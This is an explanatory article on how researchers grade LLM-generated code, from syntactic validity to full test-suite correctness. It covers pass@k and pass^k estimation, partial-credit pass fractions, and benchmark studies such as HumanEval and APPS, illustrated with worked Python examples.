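# Correctness of LLM-generated code: syntactic validity, partial correctness and full correctness

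## What does it mean for generated code to be valid, partly correct or correct?

The correctness of code from a large language model (LLM) is the extent to which the code does what the person who requested it wanted. A generated program may be invalid, meaning that it breaks the grammar of its programming language and cannot run. A valid program may still give wrong answers, or give right answers on most inputs but not all. Researchers who test code-writing tools therefore report several rates, which can differ widely. Yetistiren, Ozsoy and Tuzun (2022) tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code inside an editor, in *Assessing the Quality of GitHub Copilot’s Code Generation*, and found that more than nine in ten of its programs were valid but fewer than three in ten were correct.

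### From a prompt to a program

An LLM is a statistical model of text, trained on a very large collection of documents, including public source code, to predict the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol). To generate a program, software gives the model a prompt, gets a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. No step in this loop runs the code or compares it with the request, though a separate tool can do so afterwards.

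GitHub and OpenAI introduced Copilot in June 2021. Its prompt consists largely of what the programmer has already typed. In *An Empirical Evaluation of GitHub Copilot's Code Suggestions*, Nguyen and Nadi (2022) call the main parts the "query context": a comment in plain language, a function's name, and its parameters (the inputs it takes). Copilot also drew on the rest of the file and project, in a way its makers had not disclosed. A Copilot-style completion is code that a tool suggests inside an editor, based on the surrounding code, a function name or a comment.

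For example, Yetistiren and colleagues gave Copilot a problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that many studies use. The prompt contains the name of a function, `has_close_elements`, a description of what it should do, and two worked examples. The function takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and should check whether any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold. Copilot filled in the body with two nested loops that compare each number with every later one and return `True` at the first close pair.

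The prompt's description of what the program must do is its specification. A unit test calls the function on one input and compares the result with the answer the specification requires. For one list of six numbers, for instance, the answer must be `True` at a threshold of 0.3 and `False` at 0.05. This problem's seven tests form its test suite.

Before any test can run, other software has to process the program's text. A parser works out the text's grammatical structure and rejects text that doesn't follow the language's grammar. A compiler translates the program into another form, usually a lower-level one, and may also check it for certain errors. An interpreter carries out the program's instructions.

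### The order of grades

Each of these tools, and each test, supports a different claim about the code. From weakest to strongest, the claims are as follows.

| Grade | What the code must do | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic validity | Follow the grammar of its language, so that a parser accepts it | Undefined names, mismatched types, crashes, wrong answers |
| Compilability | Parse, and also pass the checks that precede running, such as types and declared names | Crashes, endless loops, wrong answers |
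| Execution validity | Run on the given inputs without raising an error | Wrong answers; crashes on other inputs |
| Partially correct | Pass at least one test but not all | At least one tested behaviour, and perhaps others |
| Fully correct | Pass every test in the suite | Behaviour on inputs outside the suite |
| Correct on every input | Meet the specification wherever it applies | The specification may not express what the user wanted |

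A parser checks only syntax. The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* chapter shows a loop without its colon, which produces a `SyntaxError` before any code runs. The expression `4 + spam*3` parses, but if the program hasn't defined `spam`, the error appears only when the interpreter reaches that line.

A compiler can catch more errors, depending on the language. In Java, the compiler knows the type of every variable and expression, which helps detect errors at compile time, according to Oracle's language specification. But type checking does little to ensure that an answer is right. A sample program in the same specification compiles without errors but prints −727379968 as the square of one million, because the true result is too large for the number type it uses. The program then stops on a division by zero.

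Running the code reveals crashes, but only those that the supplied inputs trigger. Tests also check the program's output against expected answers. They allow finer scores, such as the pass fraction (the share of a problem's tests that a program passes) and pass@k (the estimated chance that at least one of *k* generated programs passes every test).

Full functional correctness means that the code meets its specification. In practice researchers judge it by running tests, so "fully correct" means that the code passed every test in a particular suite. Most functions accept far more inputs than anyone could test, and only a mathematical proof can establish that the code is correct for all of them. Program verification is the field concerned with such proofs, and *Exploring the Verifiability of Code Generated by GitHub Copilot* (2022) set out to apply it to Copilot's output. In that field, "partial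 correctness" means instead that the program gives the right answer whenever it terminates.

### One function in five versions

Suppose the specification asks for a program that takes any integer and returns the sum of its decimal digits, ignoring a minus sign. The test suite uses the inputs 0, 7, 305, 9999 and −47, with expected answers 0, 7, 8, 36 and 11. Here are five programs that a model might produce.

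```python
# Version 1
def digit_sum(n)
    return sum(int(d) for d in str(abs(n)))

# Version 2
def digit_sum(n):
    return sum(int(d) for d in digits)

# Version 3
def digit_sum(n):
    return sum(int(d) for d in str(n))

# Version 4
def digit_sum(n):
    n = abs(n)
    return n % 10 + n // 10

# Version 5
def digit_sum(n):
    return sum(int(d) for d in str(abs(n)))
```

In this code, `abs` removes a minus sign, `str` turns a number into text, and `int` turns each character of the text back into a number. For a positive number, `n % 10` gives the last digit and `n // 10` gives the number without that digit.

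| Version | 0 | 7 | 305 | 9999 | −47 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | does not parse | does not parse | does not parse | does not parse | does not parse | 0 of 5 |
| 2 | error | error | error | error | error | 0 of 5 |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass | pass | error | 4 of 5 |
| 4 | pass | pass | wrong (35) | wrong (1008) | pass | 3 of 5 |
| 5 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 5 of 5 |

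Version 1 does not parse because its first line lacks the colon at the end. It is otherwise identical to version 5, so a program can get the lowest grade even if it is one character away from passing everything. Version 2 parses, but it never defines `digits`, so every call raises a `NameError`. Version 3 works except on negative numbers, where it crashes trying to convert the minus sign into a digit. Version 4 never crashes on an integer, but it adds the last digit to the rest of the number as if the rest were also a single digit. This gives the right answer for numbers of one or two digits and the wrong one for 305.

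Version 5 passes all five tests but fails the specification for very long integers. The specification covers any integer, but current versions of Python, by default, raise an error when converting an integer of more than 4,300 digits to text. None of the tests uses a number anywhere near that long.

### The verdicts of programming sites

Many studies leave the grading to websites such as LeetCode, where programmers practise on set problems. A user submits a program, the site runs it against its own tests, and a judging system returns a verdict. Nguyen and Nadi list five of them, which correspond to the grades roughly like this:

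| Verdict | What happened | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Compile Error | The code did not compile, so no test ran | Not compilable |
| Runtime Error | At least one test ended in an error | Not execution-valid on that input |
| Time Limit Exceeded | At least one test ran for too long | Too slow on that input; its answer there remains unknown |
| Wrong Answer | The code ran, but at least one output differed from the expected one | Not fully correct |
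| Accepted | Every test passed | Fully correct on that suite |

A program that crashes can pass more tests than one that gives a wrong answer, so the verdicts in the table are not a ranking. Among the digit-sum programs, version 3 would receive Runtime Error and version 4 Wrong Answer, although version 3 passes more tests. Version 2 would also receive Runtime Error, but it passes no tests.

A one-word verdict on a program has to summarize its results on many tests. For this reason, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024), who built a benchmark that asks LLMs to judge programs, wrote their own judging system, which runs every test separately and records a verdict for each. The record can show, for example, that a program passed three tests and hit a runtime error on the fourth, or passed two and ran out of time on two more. Their scheme also has a label for programs that give wrong answers on some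 tests of a problem, crash on others and time out on others still.

The public sites keep less information about test results. LeetCode stops at the first failed test, so its count of passed tests is sometimes only a lower bound, as Nguyen and Nadi point out. Kattis, another judging site, also stops at the first error. According to Kattis' *List of possible judgements*, a program with the verdict Wrong Answer may be too slow, or crash, on a later test. The number of passes counted therefore depends on the order of the tests. With the five digit-sum tests in the order above, such a site would count four passes for version 3 and two for version 4. If −47 came first, it would count none for version 3 and three for version 4.

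Timeouts are the hardest outcome to place in the order of grades. Kattis ends a program that exceeds its time limit without inspecting the output, and its operators cannot tell an endless loop from a program that needed another tenth of a second to print the right answer. Evaluators also choose the time limit. Zhao and colleagues allow two seconds per test, and a program that fails under that limit could pass under a longer one.

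### Why "valid" depends on the language

The undefined name in version 2 caused an error only when the function ran. A C or Java compiler would have reported it before the program ran. The labels people usually use to explain this difference, "compiled" for C and Java and "interpreted" for Python and JavaScript, are loose. *Is Python interpreted or compiled?* (Batchelder, 2018) explains that the usual implementation of Python also compiles a program, into simple instructions called bytecode, which another piece of software then executes. Java has traditionally worked in much the same way. The visible difference is that a Java programmer runs the compiler as a separate step, while Python's compiler runs automatically when needed.

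The usefulness of compilability for grading code depends on how much the compiler checks. Python's compiler checks little beyond grammar because many names can't be resolved until the program runs. The Python documentation's *Execution model* chapter states that Python looks up a name from outside a function at run time. In its example, a program sets `i` to 10, defines a function that prints `i`, changes `i` to 42 and then calls the function, which prints 42. Similarly, version 2 would run if a later line in the file defined `digits` before anything called the function, so Python's compiler can't reject it. Java requires a declaration in scope at the point of use, so its compiler would reject the equivalent code. For Python, then, compilability adds almost nothing to syntactic validity, and the errors that a stricter compiler would have caught appear as crashes at run time.

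Nguyen and Nadi saw this happen with a single problem, which asks for the longest increasing path through a grid of numbers. Copilot's Python, JavaScript and Java solutions all called a helper function named `dfs`, but only the Java solution defined it. The Java program passed all 138 tests, while the Python and JavaScript programs failed at run time. Copilot's C solution used an undefined variable, and the compiler rejected it before any test ran. A similar mistake therefore counts as a compile error in one language and a runtime error in another, so a comparison of compile errors across languages partly reflects differences between the compilers.

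Researchers classify syntax errors differently even within one language. Nguyen and Nadi treat Python as a language without compile errors, which would place the missing colon of version 1 among the runtime errors. Zhao and colleagues follow Codeforces, a programming contest site, and put Python's syntax errors under "compilation error". *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026), a review of 24 studies, describes validity as a measure of whether code is syntactically correct, compilable or executable, though these are three separate grades.

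Yetiştiren and colleagues used the strictest of the three rules, under which a valid program had to obey Python's syntax and raise no error when it ran. The follow-up *Evaluating the Code Quality of AI-Assisted Code Generation Tools* (Yetiştiren, Özsoy and colleagues, 2023) kept that rule and gave every invalid program a correctness score of zero when computing averages. Read literally, the rule makes version 3 invalid, with a score of zero, because one of its five tests ends in an error. Nguyen and Nadi count a program as partially correct if it passes some of its tests, whatever its final verdict, so they would consider the same program a useful starting point from Copilot.

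## How is full correctness measured?

Researchers measure full correctness by running each generated program on its problem's tests. Earlier work mostly compared the program's text with a reference solution, a correct program written by a person. Some studies required an exact match. Others used BLEU, a score from machine translation research that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. BLEU can be computed without writing tests or running untrusted code.

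The weakness of this method is that a program's textual similarity to the reference doesn't show whether it behaves the same way. If version 5 of the digit-sum program is the reference, version 3 would get a high BLEU score because it lacks only the call to `abs`, even though it crashes on negative numbers. A correct program that removes one digit at a time in a loop would score low because it shares little text with the reference. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made the same general objection and tested it on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public Python code from GitHub. For each problem, they compared the BLEU scores of Codex's correct and incorrect programs. The scores overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

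BLEU can also rank models in the wrong order. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) compared two models on problems from programming sites, scoring each program against the human solution it most resembled. On interview-level problems, GPT-2 0.1B scored 29.7 and the larger GPT-Neo 2.7B scored 29.1, yet GPT-Neo fully solved about 17 of the 3,000 problems and GPT-2 about 10. Those counts are small, but GPT-Neo also passed a larger share of the tests. GPT-Neo's BLEU score also rose from 27.1 on the easiest problems to 29.3 on the hardest, even though its share of tests passed fell from 14.7% to 6.5%.

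### HumanEval

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval to grade Codex by running the programs it generated. They wrote the 164 problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, where solutions to published problems are easy to find. For example, more than ten public repositories held solutions to Codeforces problems. Each HumanEval problem has a reference solution and a set of tests, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

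To grade a model, the evaluator lets it continue the prompt until it starts something new, such as another function or a class, and then runs the finished function on the tests. Running code that nobody has read is risky because it could delete files or contact other machines. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the programs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. The sandbox combined gVisor, software that emulates the host machine's resources, and firewall rules that blocked any network connection the experiment didn't need.

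With one program per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval, while GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model of the time, solved none. With 100 programs per problem, at least one was correct for 70.2% of the problems according to the paper's abstract, or 72.3% according to its results table. Difficulty varied widely between problems. A single Codex program had a 0.9 chance of passing when the task was to add one to every number in a list, 0.17 when it was to sum the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 when it was to reverse a simple text cipher.

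These results are now out of date. By 2024 the best entry on the HumanEval leaderboard stood at 95.1%, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on HumanEval+, which has the same 164 problems but many more tests. The average success rate of a single attempt ranged from 90.7% for OpenAI's o3-pro to 95.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Even these two models have overlapping 95% confidence intervals, so the benchmark can barely separate current models. HumanEval still separates small models. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports scores from 42.5% to 80.2% on the original benchmark for four open models, before the extra training that the paper tests.

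*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, describes HumanEval+ as useful now only for comparison with earlier work. Scores on it are already high, and models have probably seen solutions in training because the tasks have been public for years, a problem known as contamination. Researchers have moved to larger and newer tasks, which they still grade by running the code. In SWE-bench, a model receives a real software project and a report of a bug in it, and the evaluator runs the project's tests on the model's fix. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version, had reached 97.0% by September 2026. OpenAI had already stopped reporting Verified scores in February, citing contamination, and recommended the harder SWE-bench Pro.

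Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE were the coding benchmarks that developers most often reported with leading new models in 2026, according to Kadam. DeepSWE has 113 long tasks set in 91 software projects. The tasks and the programs that check the results were written from scratch. LiveCodeBench Pro uses problems from programming contests. Evaluators can apply its method to contests held after a model's training data ends, so the model can't have seen the answers.

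### Estimating pass@k

The direct way to measure pass@k is to generate exactly *k* programs for each problem and report the share of problems for which at least one passes every test. This gives the right answer on average, but it is noisy because each problem contributes a single yes or no. Chen and colleagues instead generated 200 programs per problem for values of *k* up to 100, and calculated how often a random choice of *k* of them would include a correct one.

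Suppose that *n* programs exist for a problem and *c* of them pass. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*. There are *n* − *c* failing programs, so C(n − c, k) of the possible choices contain failures only. Dividing one number by the other gives the chance of choosing only failures, and subtracting that from one gives the estimate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

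If fewer than *k* programs failed, every choice of *k* programs includes a success, so the estimate is 1. A benchmark's score is the average estimate over its problems.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. If each program independently passes with probability *p*, then *k* programs all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The fraction in the formula is the share of all groups of *k* programs in which every program fails, so its expected value is also (1 − p)ᵏ, however many programs the evaluator generates. The expected value of the estimate is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the probability that at least one of *k* programs passes.

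The expression 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ avoids the counting and is correct for the true *p*, but an evaluator has only the estimate *c*/*n*. Substituting that estimate makes the result too low on average. It is equivalent to drawing *k* programs from the pool with replacement, so the same failing program can come up more than once and an all-failing draw becomes too likely. Chen and colleagues found that some of the error remained even when *n* was more than five times *k*. The error shrinks as *n* grows, so a team that generated more programs would report a better score for the same model.

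For example, if a model writes five programs, A to E, and only A and B pass, then *n* = 5 and *c* = 2.

- For *k* = 1, three of the five choices fail, so pass@1 = 1 − 3/5 = 0.40.
- For *k* = 2, there are ten possible pairs. Three of them (CD, CE and DE) contain no passing program, so pass@2 = 1 − 3/10 = 0.70.
- The biased formula gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. It also counts the impossible pairs CC, DD and EE as failures.

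### The chance that every program passes

Of the ten pairs in the example, only AB consists of two passing programs. The chance that both programs pass is therefore 0.10, far below the 0.70 chance that at least one does. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced this measure under the name pass^k. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools.) The estimator follows from the same counting:

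pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass@k and pass^k are equal when *k* = 1. As *k* grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

Pass@1 is the relevant rate for a programmer who sees one suggestion in an editor. Pass@10 is relevant for someone who picks from ten, provided they can tell which is correct. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k assumes an "oracle" that already knows the tests, which a person using autocomplete doesn't have. They tested Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on correct functions, on HumanEval. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one program per problem. With 100 programs per problem, the rate was 77.5% when the evaluators used the tests to pick the best one, but 44.5% when they picked the one to which the model had given the highest average probability per token, so most of the benefit of extra programs depended on having a way to check them.

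For an unattended agent that does a job once, pass@1 is still the chance of success. If the agent must do the same job repeatedly and succeed every time, the relevant measure is pass^k, which can be much lower than pass@k. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested models on 17 programming tasks from engineering simulation. An agent using Claude Opus 5 had a pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts) of 96.5% but a pass^3 (success in all three) of 77.1%.

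The ranking of models can depend on the measure, even for short functions. On HumanEval+, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 had a slightly higher pass@1 than GPT-5.6-sol (93.9% against 93.3%) but solved fewer of the problems in all five attempts (88.4% against 92.7%). Someone who checks every program would have little reason to prefer either model, but GPT-5.6-sol is the better choice for someone who runs the code without reading it.

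Pass^k concerns repeated attempts at one task. If an agent receives ten different tasks and has an independent 94% chance of completing each, it completes all ten about 54% of the time.

A model's pass@1 on a benchmark does not determine its pass@k or pass^k. A model that always solves the same 40% of problems and never solves the others has a pass@1 of 0.40, and so does a model with a 40% chance of solving each problem. Pass@2 and pass^2 are both 0.40 for the first model, but 0.64 and 0.16 for the second. Codex fell between these extremes on HumanEval. Its pass@1 was 28.8%, and with 100 programs per problem it solved about 70% of the problems. If it had had a 28.8% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them.

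### What changes a reported rate

Temperature controls how often the model picks a less probable token. At zero it always picks the most probable one, so repeated attempts usually produce the same program, and pass@k and pass^k both stay close to pass@1. Higher temperatures produce more varied programs. Each is somewhat less likely to be correct, but a large set is more likely to include a correct one. For a mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A study that reports both rates at one temperature therefore understates at least one.

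Generating more programs per problem makes the estimates steadier, but it can't make up for a small number of problems. In a run by Li and colleagues with one attempt per problem, GPT-4o scored 84.8% on the 164 problems in HumanEval+, with a 95% interval from 79.3% to 90.2%. With five attempts per problem, the interval for GPT-5.4 was still about six points wide. A two-point lead on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

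The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested five OpenAI models on HumanEval+ with 27 prompts that differed in format, persona and urgency, all at temperature zero. o3-mini scored 59.8% with the plain prompt and 91.5% with the best one. For each of the other four models, scores with the best and worst prompts differed by 6 to 15 points.

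A model's score can also depend on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and returns their results to it. In *SWE-Nexus* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 37.8% of the tasks in the scaffold Claude Code and 29.7% in OpenCode. In a third scaffold, Cline, two OpenAI models tied for first place. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports much steadier results for Claude Opus 5, which passed 34 to 37 of 45 tasks in every setting tried. But those settings were all variants of Claude Code, including a year-old release, so they are weak evidence of how much switching to a different scaffold would matter.

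Retries raise the success rate, which may be reported without mentioning them. Suppose a system runs the grading tests and writes a second program whenever the first one fails. Even if the model doesn't use the feedback, the system will reach the pass@2 rate (0.70 in the example with five programs), and its makers might report that as the success rate of "one run". If the system instead sees only tests that it wrote itself, or the examples in the problem statement, and submits one final program, that program's success rate is a fair pass@1 for the whole system, though not for a single program from the model.

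Papers still need to report the extra computation. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 programs per problem for APPS and kept those that passed the three examples in the problem statement. On introductory problems, "filtered pass@1" was 22.8%, compared with 4.1% for ordinary pass@1. Kadam argues that any technique for improving code should therefore be compared with plain repeated sampling that uses the same number of model calls. In his experiments, which mostly concerned code quality, most of the more elaborate methods did no better than generating several programs and keeping the best one, given the same number of calls.

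Letting a model run and revise its code before submitting it can improve correctness, but the effect varies. On Hamdi and colleagues' engineering tasks, this raised Claude Opus 5's pass^3 from 65.9% to 77.1%, while some other combinations of model and scaffold did worse than with a single pass. On HumanEval+, where little room for improvement remains, Li and colleagues found that access to a Python interpreter changed pass@1 by between −1.0 and +1.7 points.

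Two published rates are comparable only if both reports give the exact model and its settings, including temperature and any limit on reasoning or output length. Both also need to include the version of the benchmark and its tests, the time limit, the full prompt, the values of *n* and *k*, and the estimator used. If the model had tools, the reports also need to identify which scaffold supplied them, which test results the model could see, and how many attempts it had before the graded one. A confidence interval then shows whether the two rates differ by more than chance would produce.

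## How is partial correctness scored, and what does the score mean?

Strict accuracy is the share of problems for which the generated program passes every test, so it treats all failures alike. Version 3 of the digit-sum program passes four of its five tests and version 2 passes none, yet both count as zero. To record the difference, researchers average the programs' pass fractions over the benchmark's problems. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mean the "test case average". Yin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, call it AvgPassRatio. Yetistiren and colleagues define a program's correctness as its pass fraction, so their mean is an average of code correctness.

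If a benchmark has *P* problems, and the program for problem *i* passes a fraction *fᵢ* of that problem's tests, then:

mean pass fraction = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_P) / P

strict accuracy = (number of problems with fᵢ = 1) / P

The mean pass fraction is never lower than strict accuracy, because a program that passes every test adds the same amount to both scores, while a partially correct program adds only to the mean pass fraction.

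Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and a model's programs pass 9 of 10 tests on one and 0 of 2 on the other. The result depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average by problem | (90% + 0%) / 2 | 45% |
| Pool all the tests | 9 / 12 | 75% |
| Strict accuracy | 0 / 2 | 0% |

Pooling gives the ten-test problem five times the weight of the two-test problem. If the programs had instead passed 0 of 10 tests and 2 of 2, the three scores would be 50%, 17% and 50%. A claim that a model "passes 75% of tests" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the averaging method.

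Extra tests can also move strict accuracy and the mean pass fraction in opposite directions. HumanEval+ adds an average of more than 700 tests per problem to HumanEval. When Yin and colleagues graded the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on both, the model's strict accuracy fell from 68.9% to 62.2%, but its mean pass fraction rose from 79.7% to 81.0%. This can happen because an added test cannot raise strict accuracy, but it does raise the pass fraction of a program that passes it and fails other tests.

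The choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. On LiveCodeBench, a set of problems from programming contests, SmolLM3-3B solved 14.5% of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B solved 10.2%, but Llama had the higher mean pass fraction, 20.4% against 18.0%.

### The APPS study

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced both measures with APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 problems from sites such as Codeforces, Kattis, Codewars and AtCoder. Half of the problems are for training and half for testing. The benchmark includes 131,777 tests and 232,421 human-written solutions. The problem statements average 293 words. Some problems require a program that reads input and prints output instead of a completed function.

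The test half has 1,000 introductory problems, which most programmers with a year or two of experience could answer, 3,000 at the level of a job interview and 1,000 from competitions. These problems average 21.2 tests each, though some have only two.

The team gave GPT-2 (in two sizes) and GPT-Neo further training on the APPS training problems. GPT-3, which was far larger, received only instructions and two worked examples in its prompt. The table shows the results, in per cent, for one program per problem. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

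| Problems | Measure | GPT-2 0.1B | GPT-2 1.5B | GPT-Neo 2.7B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | Tests passed | 5.64 | 7.40 | 14.68 | 0.57 |
| Introductory | Problems solved | 1.00 | 1.30 | 3.90 | 0.20 |
| Interview | Tests passed | 6.93 | 9.11 | 9.85 | 0.65 |
| Interview | Problems solved | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Competition | Tests passed | 4.37 | 5.05 | 6.54 | 0.21 |
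| Competition | Problems solved | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All | Tests passed | 6.16 | 7.96 | 10.15 | 0.55 |
| All | Problems solved | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.12 | 0.06 |

Hendrycks and colleagues also measured syntactic validity by trying to load each program as a Python module. They counted any failure to load as a syntax error, which it almost always was. On introductory problems, about 59% of GPT-3's programs had syntax errors, compared with about 3% of GPT-Neo's. Some of GPT-3's programs failed only because of bad formatting around code that would otherwise have worked.

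About 97% of GPT-Neo's programs for the introductory problems parsed, but they passed 14.7% of the tests on average and solved 3.9% of the problems. Most of that 14.7% came from partially correct programs. The 961 programs that failed at least one test passed about 11% of their tests on average. Keeping the best of five attempts at each problem raised the average share of tests passed to 19.9% and the share of problems solved to 5.5%.

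On competition problems, every model had a strict accuracy of zero, so only the mean pass fraction separated them. On interview problems, GPT-2 1.5B ranked first on strict accuracy, while GPT-Neo ranked first on mean pass fraction. GPT-2 1.5B solved only about four more of the 3,000 interview problems than GPT-Neo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The problems with very few tests could produce false positives, meaning wrong programs that pass every test. Some problems allow only the answers "YES" and "NO", so a wrong program can easily pass two tests by chance. The team checked by hand all of GPT-Neo's passing solutions to problems with two or three tests. Of the 12 for two-test problems, 8 were false positives, as was 1 of the 6 for three-test problems.

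Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that false positives were a minor issue, with rates of 0.9% and 0.1%. These rates are low because each is a share of all the wrong programs for such problems (886 and 760), and nearly every program was wrong. The errors look more serious as a share of successes. GPT-Neo solved about 56 problems in the whole test set, so the nine false positives make up about 16% of its strict score.

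### How a pass fraction misleads

Guessing inflates partial scores more easily than strict ones, because a program gets credit for each answer it happens to match. Yetistiren and colleagues observed that Copilot sometimes wrote functions that just returned `True`, `False` or an empty list. Such a function passes any test that expects that value.

In the `has_close_elements` problem from the first section, the correct output is `True` for four of the seven tests and `False` for the other three. A function that contains only `return True` scores 57%, and one that contains only `return False` scores 43%, so both count as partially correct. On any yes-or-no problem, the better of the two constant answers passes at least half of the tests, so a score of 50% is no evidence of a working algorithm. An evaluator can calculate the best constant answer's score from the test suite and report it as a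 baseline.

A lucky guess raises the score more when the suite has fewer tests. One correct guess scores 50% on a problem with two tests, but less than 5% on a problem with 21.

The score depends on which inputs the suite uses as much as on how many. In the digit-sum example, version 3 scores 80% and version 4 scores 60%. If the suite used −7, −305 and −9999 instead of 7, 305 and 9999, version 3 would score 20%, because it crashes on negative numbers, and version 4 would still score 60%.

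These calculations assume that every test runs. HumanEval's tests for a problem are a list of assertions inside one Python function, and Python leaves that function at the first assertion that fails. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) notes that each assertion therefore has to run as a separate test to get complete results. Otherwise the count of passes is only a lower bound, as it is on LeetCode. For example, `return True` fails the second assertion for `has_close_elements`, so counting only the passes before that failure would give one out of seven instead of four.

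### Copilot's answer to HumanEval problem 66

Yetistiren and colleagues describe a program whose low score gives a poor idea of how close it is to working. Problem 66 asks for the sum of the ASCII codes of the capital letters in a string. ASCII assigns a number to each character: A is 65, B is 66, and so on. Copilot's program correctly picked out the capitals, but for each one it ran this line:

```python
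sum += ord(c) - ord('A') + 1
```

In Python, `ord(c)` is the code of the character `c`. The rest of the line converts it into the letter's position in the alphabet, so A adds 1 instead of 65. On the six examples in the prompt, the program gives these results:

| Input | Required answer | Copilot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| (empty string) | 0 | 0 |
| abAB | 131 | 3 |
| abcCd | 67 | 3 |
| helloE | 69 | 5 |
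| woArBld | 131 | 3 |
| aAaaaXa | 153 | 25 |

Each capital letter makes the program's answer 64 too low, so the program is right only on strings without capitals. The only such string among the examples is the empty string. The program scored 13% on the problem's tests. Changing the line to `sum += ord(c)` raised the score to 100%. Yetistiren and colleagues argue from this case that a low score doesn't make a program a complete failure.

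Copilot's program is a single edit away from correct, but its pass fraction does not distinguish it from a program that contains no attempt at a solution. A function that always returns 0 is right only on strings without capitals, so it passes exactly the same tests as Copilot's program in any test suite.

The opposite error also occurs, when a program with a high score would need a complete rewrite. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the task of computing, for each cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. One program multiplied all the cells together and then divided the result by each cell. The numbers became so large that the program eventually ran out of time, but it passed 84% of the tests. Another program was closer to the reference solution but passed fewer tests because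 of a logical error.

To find out how common this is, they collected 392 problems for which none of a model's 16 programs was fully correct. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, compared each program with a correct solution and sorted the programs into those that a small patch could plausibly fix and those that used a different algorithm, were too slow or fitted only the tests. Both kinds occurred on 318 problems. On 116 of these (36.5%), the program that passed the largest fraction of tests was of the second kind.

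Repeating the analysis with other instructions, and with GPT-5.4 as the judge, gave figures between 28.8% and 37.4%. The labels still depend on a model's opinion, and some programmers would rather have a slow program that gives right answers than a fast one with a bug. But if the labels are roughly right, picking the program with the highest pass fraction would select the less promising starting point about a third of the time.

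### Fraction or strict score?

Hendrycks and colleagues used the pass fraction because the models of 2021 often handled some inputs but missed corner cases, so strict accuracy could hide their progress. They expected later research might drop it once models became capable enough. Chen and colleagues, who tested Codex on APPS the same year, did not use it. They thought its only purpose was to reduce measurement variance when strict scores were very low.

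In "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", generating more programs per problem raised Codex's low scores on the APPS benchmark. Codex solved 0.02% of the competition problems with one program per problem and 3.23% with 1,000. The paper also reports one kind of partial credit, in brackets beside the main results, for programs that gave no wrong answers but timed out on some tests. Counting these programs would raise the share of interview problems solved with 1,000 programs from 3.70% to 7.94%.

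Hendrycks and colleagues have the better argument when it comes to comparing weak models on hard problems. When models solve less than 1% of the problems, strict accuracy depends on a few successes, while the pass fraction uses many more test results. Small models still solve few contest problems. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved 2.8% of LiveCodeBench but passed 13.3% of the tests. The comparison would be more convincing if it included a baseline that always gives the same answer.

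Chen and colleagues are right to insist on strict accuracy for deciding whether code is ready to use, since a program that fails known tests needs fixing first. The variance argument for scoring by the fraction of tests passed is also now much weaker on benchmarks such as HumanEval+, where current models pass every test on more than 90% of the problems.

Neither score measures how much work a repair would take, as problem 66 shows. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, argue that almost-correct answers still have some value because developers can use the failing tests to fix them. They studied formal specifications written by LLMs, not ordinary programs, but the same reasoning applies to both. This is a reason to publish the result of each test, since an average doesn't show which inputs failed.

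### Pass fractions of nine open models

*Beyond Pass Rate* (Arefin, 2026) tested nine open models on 2,707 LeetCode problems in 12 programming languages and submitted their programs to LeetCode's judge. An accepted program scored 1. Any other program scored the share of tests that LeetCode reported as passed, or zero if no count was available. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Mean pass fraction | Mean on hard problems | Problems solved in at least one language |
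|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-Coder 9B | 23.6 | 10.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 22.2 | 11.1 | 77.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18.9 | 5.5 | 52.0 |
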